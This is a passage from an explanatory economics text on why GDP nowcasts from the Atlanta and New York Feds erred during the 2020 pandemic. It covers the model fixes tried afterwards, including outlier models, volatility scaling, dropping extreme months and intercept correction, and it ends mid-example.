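The New York nowcast began to rise earlier and rose too far. In the first week of June, better surveys and better data on jobs and trade raised it from −35.5% to −25.5%, according to Sengezer (2020), in *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 rebounds to -25.5%*. Sengezer reported that it was −15.3% by 10 July. FXStreet's *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q3 2020 rises to 16.8%* (2020) gives the last nowcast before the official release as −13.7%, which was more than 19 points too high. A standard factor model gives a surprise the same weight whatever its size, so the unusually large rebounds in May and June probably moved the nowcast much too far.

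### The error at different dates

The table compares the two models at six points, using the first official figure of −32.9%. A positive error means the nowcast was too low.

| Date | GDPNow (%) | New York Fed (%) | GDPNow error | New York Fed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | −16.6 | −9.3 | −16.3 | −23.6 |
| 8 May | −34.9 | −31.2 | 2.0 | −1.7 |
| 29 May | −51.2 | −35.5 | 18.3 | 2.6 |
| 5 June | −49.1 | −25.5 | 16.2 | −7.4 |
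| 9–10 July | −35.5 | −15.3 | 2.6 | −17.6 |
| Last before release | −32.1 | −13.7 | −0.8 | −19.2 |

GDPNow was more accurate on 1 May, the New York Fed's model was more accurate from 8 May to early June, and GDPNow was far more accurate in July. In a test that used the nowcasts of 29 May, the squared error for this quarter would be 335 for GDPNow and 7 for the New York model. In a test that used the last nowcasts, the squared errors would be 0.6 and 369. GDPNow's small error on 8 May was partly luck, because its estimate was still falling from −17.6% to −53.8%.

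The Atlanta Fed found that GDPNow's errors still shrank on average during the pandemic as the GDP release approached, but they did not shrink steadily in every quarter. The estimate for 2020Q3 was 32.0% on 25 September, according to FXStreet's *Atlanta Fed's GDPNow rises to 34.6% for Q3 after US data* (2020). This was 1.1 points below the first official figure of 33.1% in BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Third Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate)* (2020). A month later, with more data, the estimate was 3.1 points too high.

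The estimate for 2020Q4 also started close to the official figure and then moved away from it. It rose from 3.5% on 6 November (investingLive, *Big jump in Atlanta Fed GDP estimate from 3.5% last*, 2020) to 11.1% on 1 December (ForexLive, *Atlanta Fed GDPNow estimate for 4Q growth ticks up to 11.1%*, 2020). The first official figure was 4.0% (BEA, *Gross Domestic Product, 4th Quarter and Year 2020 (Advance Estimate)*, 2021).

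One quarter changed the average pattern of the New York model's errors. In Siliverstovs' data for 2002 to 2019, the model's MSE fell as the GDP release approached. With the first two quarters of 2020 included, the MSE was lowest 7 to 12 weeks before the release and then rose.

### Final errors and the suspended nowcast

These are the last available estimates for each quarter. Those with a date may not be the final ones.

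| Quarter | First official figure (%) | GDPNow (%) | GDPNow error | New York Fed (%) | New York Fed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020Q1 | −4.8 | −1.0 | −3.8 | 1.5 (3 April) | −6.3 |
| 2020Q2 | −32.9 | −32.1 | −0.8 | −13.7 | −19.2 |
| 2020Q3 | 33.1 | 36.2 (27 October) | −3.1 | 13.8 (16 October) | 19.3 |
| 2020Q4 | 4.0 | 7 to 8 (inferred) | −3 to −4 | 2.6 (22 January) | 1.4 |
| 2021Q1 | 6.4 | 7.9 | −1.5 | – | – |

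The 2020Q3 estimates come from Sengezer and Virginia Tech (2020), and the New York nowcast for 2020Q4 comes from Calculated Risk's *Q4 GDP Forecasts* (2021). GDPNow's error for 2020Q4 is inferred from its average final error from 2020Q1 to 2021Q2, which was 2.20 points, ignoring sign. The six errors therefore add up to 13.2 points. The four other GDPNow errors in the table add up to 9.2, which leaves about 4 points for 2020Q4 and 2021Q2 together. Most of this probably belongs to 2020Q4, because the Atlanta Fed names 2020Q1 and 2020Q4 as the two quarters in which GDPNow did especially badly compared with professional forecasters.

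Before the pandemic, GDPNow's average final error was 0.51 point, almost the same as the Blue Chip survey's 0.52. From 2020Q1 to 2021Q2, the survey's average error rose to 1.58 points, less than GDPNow's. But the survey figure is an average of dozens of forecasts, and GDPNow's error looks less unusual when compared with those of individual forecasters.

Errors in the components also partly offset each other. In the pandemic quarters, the average errors in the contributions of consumption, investment, inventories, trade and government spending add up to 5.9 points, while the average error for GDP itself was 2.2 points. GDPNow's error of 0.8 point for 2020Q2 may therefore make its component forecasts look better than they were.

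The New York Fed suspended its nowcast in September 2021, blaming "the uncertainty around the pandemic and the consequent volatility in the data" (McGeever, Reuters). It was also working on improvements to the method, according to MNI's *NY Fed Nowcast Report Suspension*. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) write in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* that swings in many input series had made the model difficult to estimate. This would explain why the suspension came more than a year after the largest errors, since the extreme months stay in the estimation sample and can distort the coefficients long afterwards.

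### A collapse in the last month of the quarter

US industrial production fell 0.49% in January 2020, rose 0.46% in February and fell 5.55% in March. With December 2019 set to 100, the monthly levels were 99.5, 100.0 and 94.4. A forecaster who had only the first two months and assumed no change in March would have estimated average production for the quarter at 99.8, or 0.2% below December, which is a normal fluctuation. With the actual March figure, the average was 98.0.

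Even the complete data show only part of the fall, because March is only one of the quarter's three months. If production had stayed at its March level through June, its 2020Q2 average would still have been 3.6% below its 2020Q1 average.

Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanović (2020), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 recession and recovery*, nowcast 2020Q1 with 11 versions of MIDAS and U-MIDAS, using data up to the end of April. They had industrial production data for all three months, but most versions predicted an annualised fall in GDP of about 1.5%, while the first official estimate was a fall of 4.8%. None of the models predicted a fall when employment was the indicator. Employment had dropped by only 0.5% in March, probably because the payroll survey covers the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, before most of the closures.

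A late collapse therefore can't be the whole explanation. The models with industrial production did much better for business investment. Their average nowcast almost exactly matched the actual fall of 8.2%. The part of the fall in GDP that they missed was probably in services, which industrial production does not cover.

GDPNow's error supports the same conclusion. Consumer spending on services fell by a record 9.5% in March, but GDPNow had March data only for electricity and gas use and for restaurant meals and drinks, according to the Atlanta Fed. A fall that large in the third month lowers the quarter's average by about 3.2%, or 12% at an annual rate. Consumer services make up a little under half of US GDP, so this alone takes more than 5 percentage points off annualized GDP growth. If GDPNow had predicted the rest of March's services spending correctly, it would have slightly overestimated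 the fall in consumer spending.

Higgins (2021), in *How Has GDPNow Performed during the Pandemic?*, points out that professional forecasters could use other data on services, such as figures on people's movements and on activity in travel and hospitality. Forecasters surveyed by CNBC just before the release predicted a fall of 5.3%, half a percentage point from the official figure. GDPNow's methods and data sources were fixed, so it could not add such data when they became useful.

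### Surveys that count firms

Many business surveys ask firms whether output rose, fell or stayed the same compared with the month before. The index is the percentage of firms reporting a rise plus half the percentage reporting no change, so 50 means that rises and falls balance. It does not measure how large the changes are. In this invented example, 60 of 100 equally large firms report a fall and the other 40 report no change:

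| | Fall at each of the 60 firms | Index | Change in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary downturn | 2% | 20 | −1.2% |
| Lockdown | 25% | 20 | −15% |

Suppose a regression on past downturns gives

growth = 0.04 × (index − 50)

The nowcast is −1.2% in both cases. If all 100 firms report a fall, the index is zero and the nowcast is −2.0%, the lowest this equation can produce. The number of firms reporting a fall is a good guide to the size of the fall in an ordinary downturn because the two tend to rise together, but they no longer do so in a lockdown.

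Surveys can also mislead in a rebound. Suppose output averaged 100 in the previous quarter, then fell to 80 in April before rising to 84 in May and 88 in June. Every firm reports a fall in April. In May and June, half report a rise and half report no change. The index is then 0, 75 and 75, which averages 50, so the bridge equation predicts no change in GDP, although output for the quarter is down 16%. This may partly explain why the New York nowcast rose so far in June and July, though jobs, trade and spending data also pushed it up.

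In the test by Foroni and colleagues, the average of the models using a purchasing managers' index showed no downturn in 2020Q1. This was probably partly because the index counts slow deliveries as a sign of strong demand, but in March 2020 many suppliers were slow because the pandemic had disrupted their work. An index of financial conditions also gave no sign of a downturn, while the models using expected share price volatility were among the most pessimistic.

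### The lowest growth rate a tree can predict

*Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović, 2021) points out that a decision tree cannot predict a fall deeper than any in its sample, and neither can a random forest, which averages many trees.

The six invented quarters from the earlier tree example show how a tree differs from a linear regression. Their survey values ran from 1.2 down to −2.6, and the lowest growth rate was −0.6%. A tree with one split grouped the two worst quarters together. An OLS regression on the same six quarters gives ŷ = 0.36 + 0.346x.

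| Survey value | Tree (%) | Linear regression (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.6 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| −5 | −0.40 | −1.37 |
| −10 | −0.40 | −3.10 |

More splits could lower the tree's prediction no further than −0.60%, whereas US output fell 9.5% in 2020Q2. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues say that boosted trees have the same limit. Strictly, a sum of trees can go beyond past values if several indicators fall together for the first time, but each tree can add only a limited amount.

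The limit also has an advantage, since it prevents absurd predictions. To remove it, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used the macroeconomic random forest, which replaces the average in each group with a small linear regression:

yₜ = X̃ₜβₜ + εₜ

Here X̃ₜ is a short list of variables, such as the last two values of the series and a few factors. The forest sets the coefficients βₜ for each month using a much larger dataset. Because the prediction is linear in X̃ₜ, it can be lower than any value in the sample.

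They tested this on the United Kingdom, using 112 monthly UK series and 19 US ones from 1998 on. The targets were 12 monthly series, including employment, hours worked and industrial production, but not GDP. Starting in January 2008, they forecast each series one, two and three months ahead, re-estimated the models every month on an expanding window, and used an autoregression as the benchmark. The test ended between September and November 2020, depending on the series.

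Total hours worked fell and recovered by unprecedented amounts in 2020. These are the relative MSEs for hours one month ahead:

| Model | 2008–2019 | 2008–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Boosted trees | 0.92 | 1.41 |
| Neural network | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| Ridge regression | 0.96 | 1.66 |
| Macroeconomic forest, lagged hours only | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Macroeconomic forest, with four factors | 0.94 | 0.70 |

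When nine months of 2020 were included, the ordinary random forest went from 10% better than the benchmark to 33% worse, while the macroeconomic forests improved. Like the macroeconomic forests, ridge regression can extrapolate, but it did worst, so being able to extrapolate is not enough for a model to do well. None of the differences for hours worked was statistically significant.

The macroeconomic forest did much worse on other series and horizons. For hours three months ahead, its four versions had relative MSEs between 1.41 and 4.61 over 2008–2020, compared with 1.03 for the ordinary forest. For industrial production one month ahead, their relative MSEs were between 1.23 and 1.52, compared with 0.94 for the ordinary forest and 0.76 for boosted trees.

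Extrapolation caused especially large errors for the housing part of the retail price index. The only recession in the training data was that of 2008–09, when house prices and economic activity fell together, so many models predicted another fall in 2020, but housing prices dipped only slightly. From January 2020 on, the one-month relative MSE was 9.8 for the ordinary forest, 59 for ridge regression and 106 for a macroeconomic forest with two factors. It was only 0.54 for a macroeconomic forest whose linear part used six lags of the series and no factors. The experiment confirms that the limit on trees can matter, but a model without that limit must still capture the right relation between the indicators and the target.

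### Lagged growth and the rebound

Growth in one quarter is usually a little like growth in the quarter before, and many models include lagged GDP for this reason. In 2020Q3 it pointed the wrong way. Take an AR(1) with average annualised growth of 2.5% and a coefficient of 0.35, values chosen for illustration:

ŷₜ = 2.5 + 0.35(yₜ₋₁ − 2.5)

| Quarter | Growth in previous quarter | AR(1) prediction | Official growth | AR(1) error | Error of historical mean |
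|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020Q3 | −32.9 | −9.9 | 33.1 | 43.0 | 30.6 |
| 2020Q4 | 33.1 | 13.2 | 4.0 | −9.2 | 1.5 |

The AR(1) predicts another deep fall in 2020Q3 and a boom in 2020Q4. Over the two quarters, its total squared error is about twice that of the historical mean. In an ordinary recession, the weakness that caused one bad quarter often lasts into the next. In 2020, much of the fall came from closures, and output recovered quickly when they ended.

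The New York Fed's model made a similar error. Calculated Risk reported that its nowcast for 2020Q3 was −12.5% on 12 June, although the economy was already recovering. A factor model's transition equation carries part of a collapse forward, much as lagged GDP does. Two weeks later the nowcast was 1.5%, according to FXStreet's *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 improves to -16.3%* (2020). In mid-October, after the quarter had ended, it was 13.8%, still 19 points below the first official figure.

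In GDPNow, the problem appeared in a small part of state and local government spending. Public hospitals and universities charge fees, which the BEA subtracts from government spending to avoid counting them twice. These fees plunged in 2020Q2. GDPNow projected a further plunge in 2020Q3, but the fees rebounded strongly. The model therefore subtracted too little and overestimated government spending. Higgins found similar errors in the next two quarters.

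For 2021Q1, GDPNow's final forecast for growth in state and local spending was 14.6%, while the BEA's estimate was 1.7%. The day before the GDP release, the Atlanta Fed ran a modified version that reduced the pandemic's influence on some of the equations. It predicted growth of 1.3% in state and local spending and 5.5% in GDP, compared with 7.9% for GDP in the published forecast. State and local spending accounted for more than half of that 2.4-point difference. The official GDP figure was 6.4%, so the modified forecast was 0.9 points too low and the published one was 1.5 points too high.

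## Changes made to the models from 2020 to 2024

In the four years after the errors of 2020, economists tried several ways of handling the extreme months when estimating their models. Some left those months out, some gave them less weight, and some built models that treat them as exceptions. Others corrected the nowcasts directly. Dropping the extreme months and giving them less weight produce similar coefficients, so economists mainly disagree about how much uncertainty to attach to nowcasts after such a shock.

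### How one quarter can outweigh forty

In a regression of GDP growth on one indicator, the OLS slope is

b = Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)²

Each quarter's weight in the estimated slope depends on the square of the indicator's distance from its average. Suppose that over 40 ordinary quarters a survey has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, GDP growth averages 0.5%, and the slope is 0.3. The slope's numerator is then 12 and its denominator is 40. Adding a quarter in which the survey falls to −10 and GDP falls by 9.5% raises them to 109.6 and 137.6, and the slope to 0.80.

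The new slope is a weighted average of the old slope, 0.3, and the slope of a line from the ordinary average to the new point, 1.0. The new quarter has 71% of the weight and the other 40 quarters together have 29%. In the next mild slowdown, with the survey at −1, the old equation predicts growth of 0.20% and the new one predicts a fall of 0.35%. With an expanding window, the forecaster would need about 600 ordinary quarters, or 150 years, to bring the slope down to 0.4.

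Including the pandemic quarters can change the sign of the coefficient on lagged GDP. In an invented sample of 40 quarters, growth has a mean of 0.6%, a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points and an AR(1) coefficient of 0.35. Adding the first official US figures for 2020, which at quarterly rates were −1.2, −9.5, 7.4 and 1.0%, lowers the coefficient to −0.26, so the model predicts that a strong quarter will follow a weak one.

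### Leaving the months out

The simplest remedy is to estimate the coefficients without the extreme months. In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2021) changed only the estimation sample of their pre-pandemic 11-variable Bayesian VAR, which they ran from 1964 to January 2020. They still used later data to forecast, by running the Kalman filter up to the latest month with the coefficients fixed and simulating the economy forward from there. They published the results every month from April 2020 to August 2021, so these forecasts did not benefit from hindsight.

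The model did badly at first. At the end of April 2020, it predicted that GDP would fall 2.8% in the second quarter, at a quarterly rate, but GDP actually fell 9.4%. A month later, with the April data included, it predicted that GDP would stay 15 to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021. Shocks to these variables had lasted a long time in past recessions, so the model's coefficients implied that the collapse would too. The median forecast in the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters was much more accurate.

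Including the new data in the estimation made the May forecast even worse. The median path for GDP fell to more than 40% below its December 2019 level by the end of 2020, compared with about 20% below when the sample ended in January. The forecast range also became much wider, mainly because the extreme April data raised the estimated variance of the shocks.

From July 2020 on, the model with the shorter sample was about as accurate as the professional forecasters. In July it predicted that GDP would return to its pre-pandemic level in the second half of 2021. The professional forecasters' median forecast was 3 to 5% lower and less accurate. Schorfheide and Song eventually recommended dropping only March to June 2020 and using all later months. In the journal version, Schorfheide and Song (2024) still concluded that dropping those months is a promising alternative to more complex models.

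The evidence comes from 17 monthly forecasts of a single episode, and Schorfheide and Song compared them in charts because they considered the sample too short for summary statistics. Most of the good results are for forecasts several quarters ahead, so they do not show that dropping March to June 2020 improves a nowcast made in the last weeks of a quarter. The choice of those months also depended on hindsight, since nobody knew in June 2020 that the worst was over.

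### Keeping the months with a larger error variance

Lenza and Primiceri (2022), in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, keep the extreme months but assume that their shocks came from a wider distribution. In the monthly version that Schorfheide and Song tested, the VAR becomes

zₘ = c + Φ₁zₘ₋₁ + … + Φₚzₘ₋ₚ + sₘuₘ

where sₘ is 1 before the pandemic. It takes a separate value, s̄₀, s̄₁ and s̄₂, in each of the first three pandemic months and then declines:

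s = 1 + (s̄₂ − 1)ρʲ

Here j is the number of months since the third one, and ρ is between 0 and 1. The forecaster estimates the three values and ρ from the data. Dividing the equation for each month by sₘ makes the error variance the same everywhere, so a month with s = 10 gets 1/100 of the normal weight. In the invented survey example, the slope changes like this:

| Treatment of the extreme quarter | Slope | Nowcast with the survey at −1 (%) |
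|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 0.80 | −0.35 |
| s = 3 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| s = 10 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Dropped | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With a large s, the result is almost the same as dropping the quarter. But s also affects the forecast range, which therefore depends on how fast s declines. If s̄₂ is 10, shocks in the model are back to about their normal size after a year when ρ is 0.6, but are still 3.5 times that size when ρ is 0.9. Schorfheide and Song found that this method gave point forecasts similar to theirs but unreasonably wide ranges, because the estimated decline was slow.

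The method also applies the same s to every variable, which assumes that the shocks to employment, prices and interest rates all grew by the same factor and returned to normal at the same rate. Cascaldi-Garcia objects to this assumption in *Pandemic Priors*. He instead adds a dummy variable for each pandemic period, equal to 1 in that period and 0 otherwise. If a dummy's coefficient is unrestricted, it absorbs the whole error of its period, which affects the other coefficients in the same way as dropping the period. A prior that pulls the dummy's coefficient towards zero keeps some of the period's information. In his application, the best prior discounted most, but not all, of the pandemic signal.

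Another option is to include the pandemic itself as a variable. Ng (2021), in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19*, adds a COVID measure to a VAR so that the other coefficients do not pick up its effects. A forecaster could instead remove the effect of hospitalisations and deaths from every series before estimating the VAR. However, *Time Series Estimation of the Dynamic Effects of Disaster-Type Shock* (2021) warns that this rules out any feedback from the economy to the pandemic. Both approaches need data on the cause of the shock, and neither protects against a future shock with a different cause.

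### Models that expect outliers

Lenza and Primiceri's method requires the forecaster to say when the unusual period began. Carriero, Clark, Marcellino and Mertens, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2024, allow for outliers in any month. They started from a VAR with stochastic volatility. For one variable, a simplified version of their error term is

uₘ = hₘoₘεₘ

log hₘ = log hₘ₋₁ + νₘ

The volatility h changes slowly, so without the other terms a huge shock raises it for a long time. According to Schorfheide and Song, two or three months of pandemic shocks would keep the volatility in an ordinary model of this kind at implausible levels for years. The outlier factor o prevents this. It is 1 in most months but occasionally jumps to a higher value for one month, without affecting the next.

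The shock ε also has a Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. With five degrees of freedom, a shock more than five times the scale of the distribution occurs about once in 240 months, compared with about once in 1.7 million months under a normal distribution. The model can therefore accommodate an extreme month without a large change in its coefficients or long-run volatility. Schorfheide and Song report that the extended model forecast substantially better than a standard VAR with stochastic volatility.

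Antolín-Díaz, Drechsel and Petrella (2024) use the same idea in a dynamic factor model for nowcasting GDP. Outliers in this model also affect how much weight the Kalman filter gives to each release. With the gain of 0.59 from the earlier example, a surprise of 20 units moves the factor by 11.8. If the model treats the surprise as an outlier in that one series and makes R, the variance particular to the indicator, 100 times as large, the gain falls to 0.011 and the factor moves by only 0.2.

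Discounting an extreme observation is right for a strike or a data error, but it would have been badly wrong in April 2020, when the whole economy had collapsed. If P, the variance of the factor estimate, becomes 100 times as large along with the noise variance, the gain returns to 0.59. The model therefore has to distinguish an outlier in one series from a large common shock. This is easier when many series are available for the same month, but the first extreme release of a crisis may be the only one available. An outlier model also can't predict from the first extreme month whether the turbulence will continue.

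### Regression trees inside a mixed-frequency VAR

The methods so far keep the equations linear. Huber, Koop and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs*, a paper published in a journal in 2023, replaced each linear equation with the sum of 250 small regression trees:

zₘ = F(zₘ₋₁, …, zₘ₋₅) + uₘ

Here F stands for the trees. The method, Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), uses priors that keep each tree small, so no single tree explains much of the data.

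A single tree for German GDP illustrates the advantage of trees over linear equations. When the first half of 2020 was added to the data, the algorithm put a new split at the top of the tree to separate out months in which industrial production had fallen by more than about 17% the month before. The six pandemic months went into this new branch, and the rest of the tree did not change. In a linear equation, the same six months would have changed the coefficients for all other months.

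The test covered Germany, Spain, France and Italy, with six variables for each country and data from 2005 on. Huber and colleagues used real-time vintages and made a nowcast for each month of the quarter, starting in 2011Q1. The benchmark was a linear mixed-frequency VAR. These are the RMSEs for nowcasts of the third month, in points of quarterly growth:

| Country | Trees, to 2019Q4 | Linear, to 2019Q4 | Trees, to 2020Q2 | Linear, to 2020Q2 |
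|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Spain | 0.35 | 0.40 | 2.81 | 2.96 |
| France | 0.31 | 0.30 | 2.06 | 1.50 |
| Italy | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.76 | 1.56 |

Across all three months and four countries, the tree model had the lower RMSE in 10 of 12 cases before the pandemic, but in only four when the first two quarters of 2020 are included. In Germany, those two quarters account for almost 90% of the tree model's total squared error. The tree model probably did worse because its ability to extrapolate is limited.

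Huber and colleagues nevertheless report substantial improvements, because they also scored the range of outcomes around each nowcast. These are the total log scores for the third month, with the sign reversed so that lower is better, as in the earlier discussion of stochastic volatility:

| Country | Trees, to 2019Q4 | Linear, to 2019Q4 | Trees, to 2020Q2 | Linear, to 2020Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
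| Germany | 46 | 67 | 86 | 144 |
| Spain | 27 | 90 | 368 | 682 |
| France | 33 | 49 | 753 | 1,142 |
| Italy | 7 | 27 | 314 | 593 |

The trees had the better log score in every country and every month, with or without the pandemic. When the indicators take values that did not occur in the earlier data, the new branch contains only one or two months. So few observations provide little information about growth in that branch, and the prior allows a wide range of values, so the forecast range widens immediately.

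The predicted distributions in Huber and colleagues' model were still far too narrow. They converted each outcome's position in its predicted distribution into a score that would have a variance of 1 if the distributions were accurate. In the sample up to 2020Q2, the variance for the third month was 5.2 for Germany and between 14.7 and 19.8 for the other countries, compared with 8.8 for Germany and between 16.4 and 36.4 for the others in the linear model. Adding COVID cases and Google's data on people's movements improved accuracy in some cases, even though these series were only a few months long.

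### What dropping the months does to the stated uncertainty

Economists mostly agree that the extreme months should have little influence on the coefficients. Lenza and Primiceri accept that dropping those months may be good enough for estimating the coefficients, but they object to forecasting with the resulting model. In the 2020 working paper, *How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020*, they wrote that doing so "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the 2022 version, they wrote only that it may do so.

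In the invented survey example, suppose the errors in the 40 ordinary quarters have a standard deviation of 0.4 point. A forecaster who drops the extreme quarter reports a 95% range of about ±0.8 point. The equation's error in that quarter was −7.0 points, more than 17 standard deviations, so a repeat would be practically impossible under this estimate. If the forecaster keeps the old coefficients but includes that error in the variance, the standard deviation rises to 1.16 points and the range to ±2.3 points. This range is too wide for almost every ordinary quarter, and an error of −7.0 points would still be about six standard deviations from zero.

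A model with a single variance can't give a satisfactory forecast range for both ordinary and extreme quarters. Among the more complex methods, Lenza and Primiceri's model gives a wide range at first and narrows it gradually, while a model with outliers returns to a narrow range sooner but always allows a small chance of another extreme month.

The timing of the forecast also matters. In May 2020, a range based on the size of pre-pandemic shocks was clearly too narrow, since more lockdowns or a sudden reopening could have moved GDP by several percent. By 2021 the shocks were much smaller, and Schorfheide and Song could argue that dropping four months of data was enough. But they judged the ranges by what happened later, and a forecaster who expected further large shocks in 2020 was not unreasonable just because those shocks did not occur.

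One argument for keeping the pandemic months at full weight is that the pandemic may have permanently changed how the economy works, which would make the newest data the most relevant. Schorfheide and Song say that older data should perhaps get less weight in that case. But their forecasts after July 2020 were accurate, which suggests that the old economic relationships mostly survived, at least for a year or so.

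*Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) combines the two approaches. It estimates the main coefficients on data up to 2019Q4, then adds a separate COVID factor for 2020 and 2021 and uses an adapted version of Lenza and Primiceri's method for the volatility. The pandemic data therefore affect the estimated uncertainty but not the main coefficients.

### Correcting nowcasts for 2020 with the errors of 2008

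None of these methods helps much with the first nowcast of a crisis, when the extreme data have not yet arrived. Foroni and colleagues looked for simple improvements to the MIDAS and U-MIDAS nowcasts for 2020Q1, which had missed most of the fall in GDP. They compared four:

- Pooling: take the mean or median of the nowcasts from all the models.
- Moving-average terms: add the model's previous error to the equation, as in yₜ = … + uₜ + γuₜ₋₁. If γ is positive, a nowcast that was too high last time lowers the next one.
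- Similar periods: estimate the model only on quarters that resemble the one being predicted, here those around the financial crisis.
- Intercept correction: add the error that the same model made at the matching point of the financial crisis.

Pooling and the moving-average terms were first tested on the financial crisis. The models used data up to September 2008 to predict GDP growth for every quarter from 2008Q3 to 2013Q2. With industrial production as the indicator, the best single model, a U-MIDAS regression, had an MSE of 0.62 relative to an autoregression. The median forecast of all the models had a relative MSE of 0.64, and the mean forecast had 0.66. Pooling was therefore a safe choice, but the pooled forecasts also underestimated the recession and predicted too fast a recovery, because most of the models made the same errors. Moving-average terms usually made the predictions worse.

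They could not test the other two methods on 2008, since no earlier crisis was similar enough, and went straight to 2020Q1. For the intercept correction, they matched 2020Q1 with 2008Q3:

corrected nowcast for 2020Q1 = nowcast for 2020Q1 + (actual growth in 2008Q3 − nowcast for 2008Q3)

These are the average nowcasts for each indicator, at annual rates. The 2008Q3 errors come from the difference between the corrected and uncorrected nowcasts. The models in the last column use only data from 2008Q1 to 2011Q3. The first official figure for 2020Q1 was −4.8%.

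| Indicator | Uncorrected | Error in 2008Q3 | Intercept correction | Similar periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −1.33 | 0.79 | −0.54 | −4.22 |
| Employment | 1.98 | −1.07 | 0.91 | −0.63 |
| Corporate bond spread | −0.43 | −2.48 | −2.91 | 1.23 |
| Expected share price volatility | −0.34 | −4.32 | −4.66 | −7.56 |
| Purchasing managers' index | 2.06 | −3.51 | −1.45 | −0.67 |
| Financial conditions | 2.99 | −3.93 | −0.94 | −0.58 |
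| Average nowcast | 0.82 | – | −1.60 | −2.07 |
| Mean absolute error | 5.62 | – | 3.20 | 3.65 |

Foroni and colleagues conclude that intercept correction worked best. It reduced the mean absolute error by 43% and improved the nowcast for five of the six indicators. The exception was industrial production. Models with that indicator had predicted too deep a fall in 2008Q3, so the correction raised a nowcast that was already too high. Intercept correction has only a small lead over the other method, estimation on similar periods. The average of that method's six nowcasts was more accurate, and its nowcast with industrial production came within 0.6 point of the official figure.

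The results also differed between countries. Intercept correction improved the 2020Q1 nowcasts for Italy, the United Kingdom and Canada, while estimating the models on similar periods produced nowcasts very close to the first official figures for Germany and Japan.

The correction probably worked because the models had the same weakness in both crises. They estimate the average relation between an indicator and GDP, and in a sudden collapse GDP falls by more than this relation implies. In both 2008Q3 and 2020Q1, the worst of the shock also came in the last month of the quarter. In a column on VoxEU, Foroni and colleagues add that both shocks were unusually large and came with high uncertainty and interest rates close to zero. But they acknowledge that the causes were different and that the financial crisis affected services less.

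A forecaster in late April 2020 could have known that the nowcasts were too high, because much of the economy had closed and the models had little data on services. It was much harder to know how much to correct them. Matching 2020Q1 with 2008Q4 would have given different corrections, and there is no theoretical rule for choosing the quarter. Foroni and colleagues used only indicators available at the end of April, but the first version of their paper is dated 6 June, more than five weeks after the official figure came out, so they knew that figure when they judged which method was best.

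Foroni and colleagues warn that the benefit of a correction is hard to determine in advance and that an unnecessary one can greatly increase the MSE. In the July version, they add that judging methods only on extreme events can favour ones that work very badly on average. Forecasters also can't use the method to determine when a crisis has begun or when to stop correcting.

The forecasts for later quarters show the danger. Rearranging the formula gives

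corrected forecast = actual growth in the earlier crisis + (new forecast − old forecast)

Every corrected forecast therefore includes the actual path of GDP after 2008, with its slow recovery. The corrected forecasts suggested that US GDP might not regain its pre-pandemic level even by the end of 2022, but it did so in 2021. Foroni and colleagues find it interesting that the corrected forecasts agreed much more closely, with one common component accounting for 94% of their variation instead of 65%. But some of this agreement is automatic because they all include the same GDP path, so it is not evidence of accuracy.

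### The revised GDPNow and New York Fed models

The Atlanta Fed changed GDPNow because the swings of 2020Q2 and 2020Q3 had distorted several of its equations, particularly those for state and local government spending. According to Higgins and McTier in *An Evaluation of GDP Nowcasts during the Pandemic*, the distorted coefficients meant that a new ISM manufacturing survey could make the forecast of government spending worse. The survey is one of the first releases for each month, and GDPNow uses it to estimate a common factor that helps predict most of the monthly series that are still missing.

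The Atlanta Fed has used a COVID-adjusted version of GDPNow since 2022Q1. Higgins and McTier compared it with the old version over the five quarters from 2021Q1 to 2022Q1. The new version clearly improved the forecasts of state and local spending, and its nowcasts no longer became less accurate after the ISM surveys for the first and second months of the quarter. The change helped mainly with early nowcasts, since the two versions gave similar results late in the quarter, after the second report on personal income and spending. The comparison probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the Atlanta Fed already knew what had gone wrong in most of these quarters when it designed the new version.

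The revision did not restore GDPNow's earlier accuracy. In 2022Q1, the new version's first quarter, its final nowcast was 0.4% growth, but the first official figure was a 1.4% fall. Most of the error came from net exports, which the revision had not targeted. GDPNow's average final error since the start of the pandemic had been 1.9 points, far above its earlier level and higher than the 1.7 points for the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of forecasters. Consumer spending on services had gone from one of the smallest sources of error to one of the largest, and better coefficients can't make up for missing data on services.

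The New York Fed made a larger change when it resumed its nowcast in September 2023 with the Staff Nowcast 2.0, which Almuzara and colleagues describe. This is still a dynamic factor model, but it allows for outliers and for changes in the size of shocks over time. The pandemic months can therefore stay in the estimation sample without dominating the coefficients. The New York Fed estimates the model with Bayesian methods and publishes a range around each nowcast. There has been no shock like that of 2020 since the relaunch, so the model's live record can't show whether it would track a genuine collapse or treat the first signs of one as outliers.

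## How pandemic quarters change which model ranks first

Nowcast errors in 2020 were so large that two or three quarters can outweigh decades of ordinary ones in an average of squared errors. When economists added these quarters to their tests, some rankings reversed, mostly between models that had been fairly close in accuracy before the pandemic. Some of these reversals are poor evidence about which model is better.

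### A lead built over 38 quarters and lost in two

In this invented example, two models nowcast GDP growth in 40 quarters, two of which fall in the pandemic. Model A is clearly better in calm quarters, but model B makes smaller errors in the pandemic.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE in the 38 calm quarters | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total squared error in those quarters | 6.08 | 9.50 |
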